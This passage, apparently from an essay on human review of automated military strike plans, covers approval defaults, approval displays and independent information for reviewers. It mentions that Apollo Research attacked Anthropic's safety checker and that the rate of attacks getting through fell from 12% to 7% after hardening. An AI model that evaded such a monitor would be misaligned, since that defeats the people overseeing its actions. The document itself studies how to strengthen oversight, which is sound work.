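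The test would need experienced crews, familiar problems as well as unfamiliar ones like those in DASH 3, and planted flaws rare enough to resemble real work. Otherwise it would have the same weakness as Olson and Sarter's experiment. Crews would also need to take it late in a shift, because Anthropic's testers grew less careful as their sessions went on.

If nobody responds to a request to approve a plan, the default should be whatever does the least harm. For most plans, that means the plan lapses or waits, and the forces involved continue with their earlier orders. But when a plan would move aircraft off an airfield that is about to be attacked, letting it lapse could leave them to be destroyed, so the commander should decide beforehand that this kind of plan goes ahead unless someone objects. A reversible plan may also start at once while the review continues. The commander should avoid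 a default that no one chose, such as the plan at the top of a ranked list.

The reviewer also needs to see what approval will cause. The "approve" button could list which aircraft will take off, which weapons they may release without asking again, and when it will be too late to recall them. Anthropic has built a version of this for its checker, which now sees the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, so it can tell what the command would destroy. Designers could test a display for people by stopping an exercise just after an approval and asking the reviewer what is about to happen. Wrong answers would reveal the mistake that killed Lieutenant White before anyone was harmed.

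The hardest condition to meet is an independent source of information. In DASH 3, people and machines worked from the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the company with the best tool had translated and adjusted the data beforehand. A reviewer with only that briefing could catch a plan that contradicted it, but not a plan based on an error in the briefing, such as the wrong range for a missile. The crew that shot down the Tornado also had almost nothing to check its screen against.

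More information helps if it is the right kind. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's checker to find weaknesses. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%, and the checker also improved against attacks Anthropic had never seen. For a strike plan, the equivalent might be a current weather report, a list of friendly flights from another command, or a phone call to the unit that would have to carry out the plan.

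Reviewing plans independently takes time and people, and militaries buy planning tools to save both. A staff could reserve full review for plans that it cannot reverse and approve written limits in advance for the rest, as an Aegis captain does with doctrine statements. The limits would need testing against ordinary traffic, and someone would have to check periodically that the plans going through without review were still the kind the staff intended.
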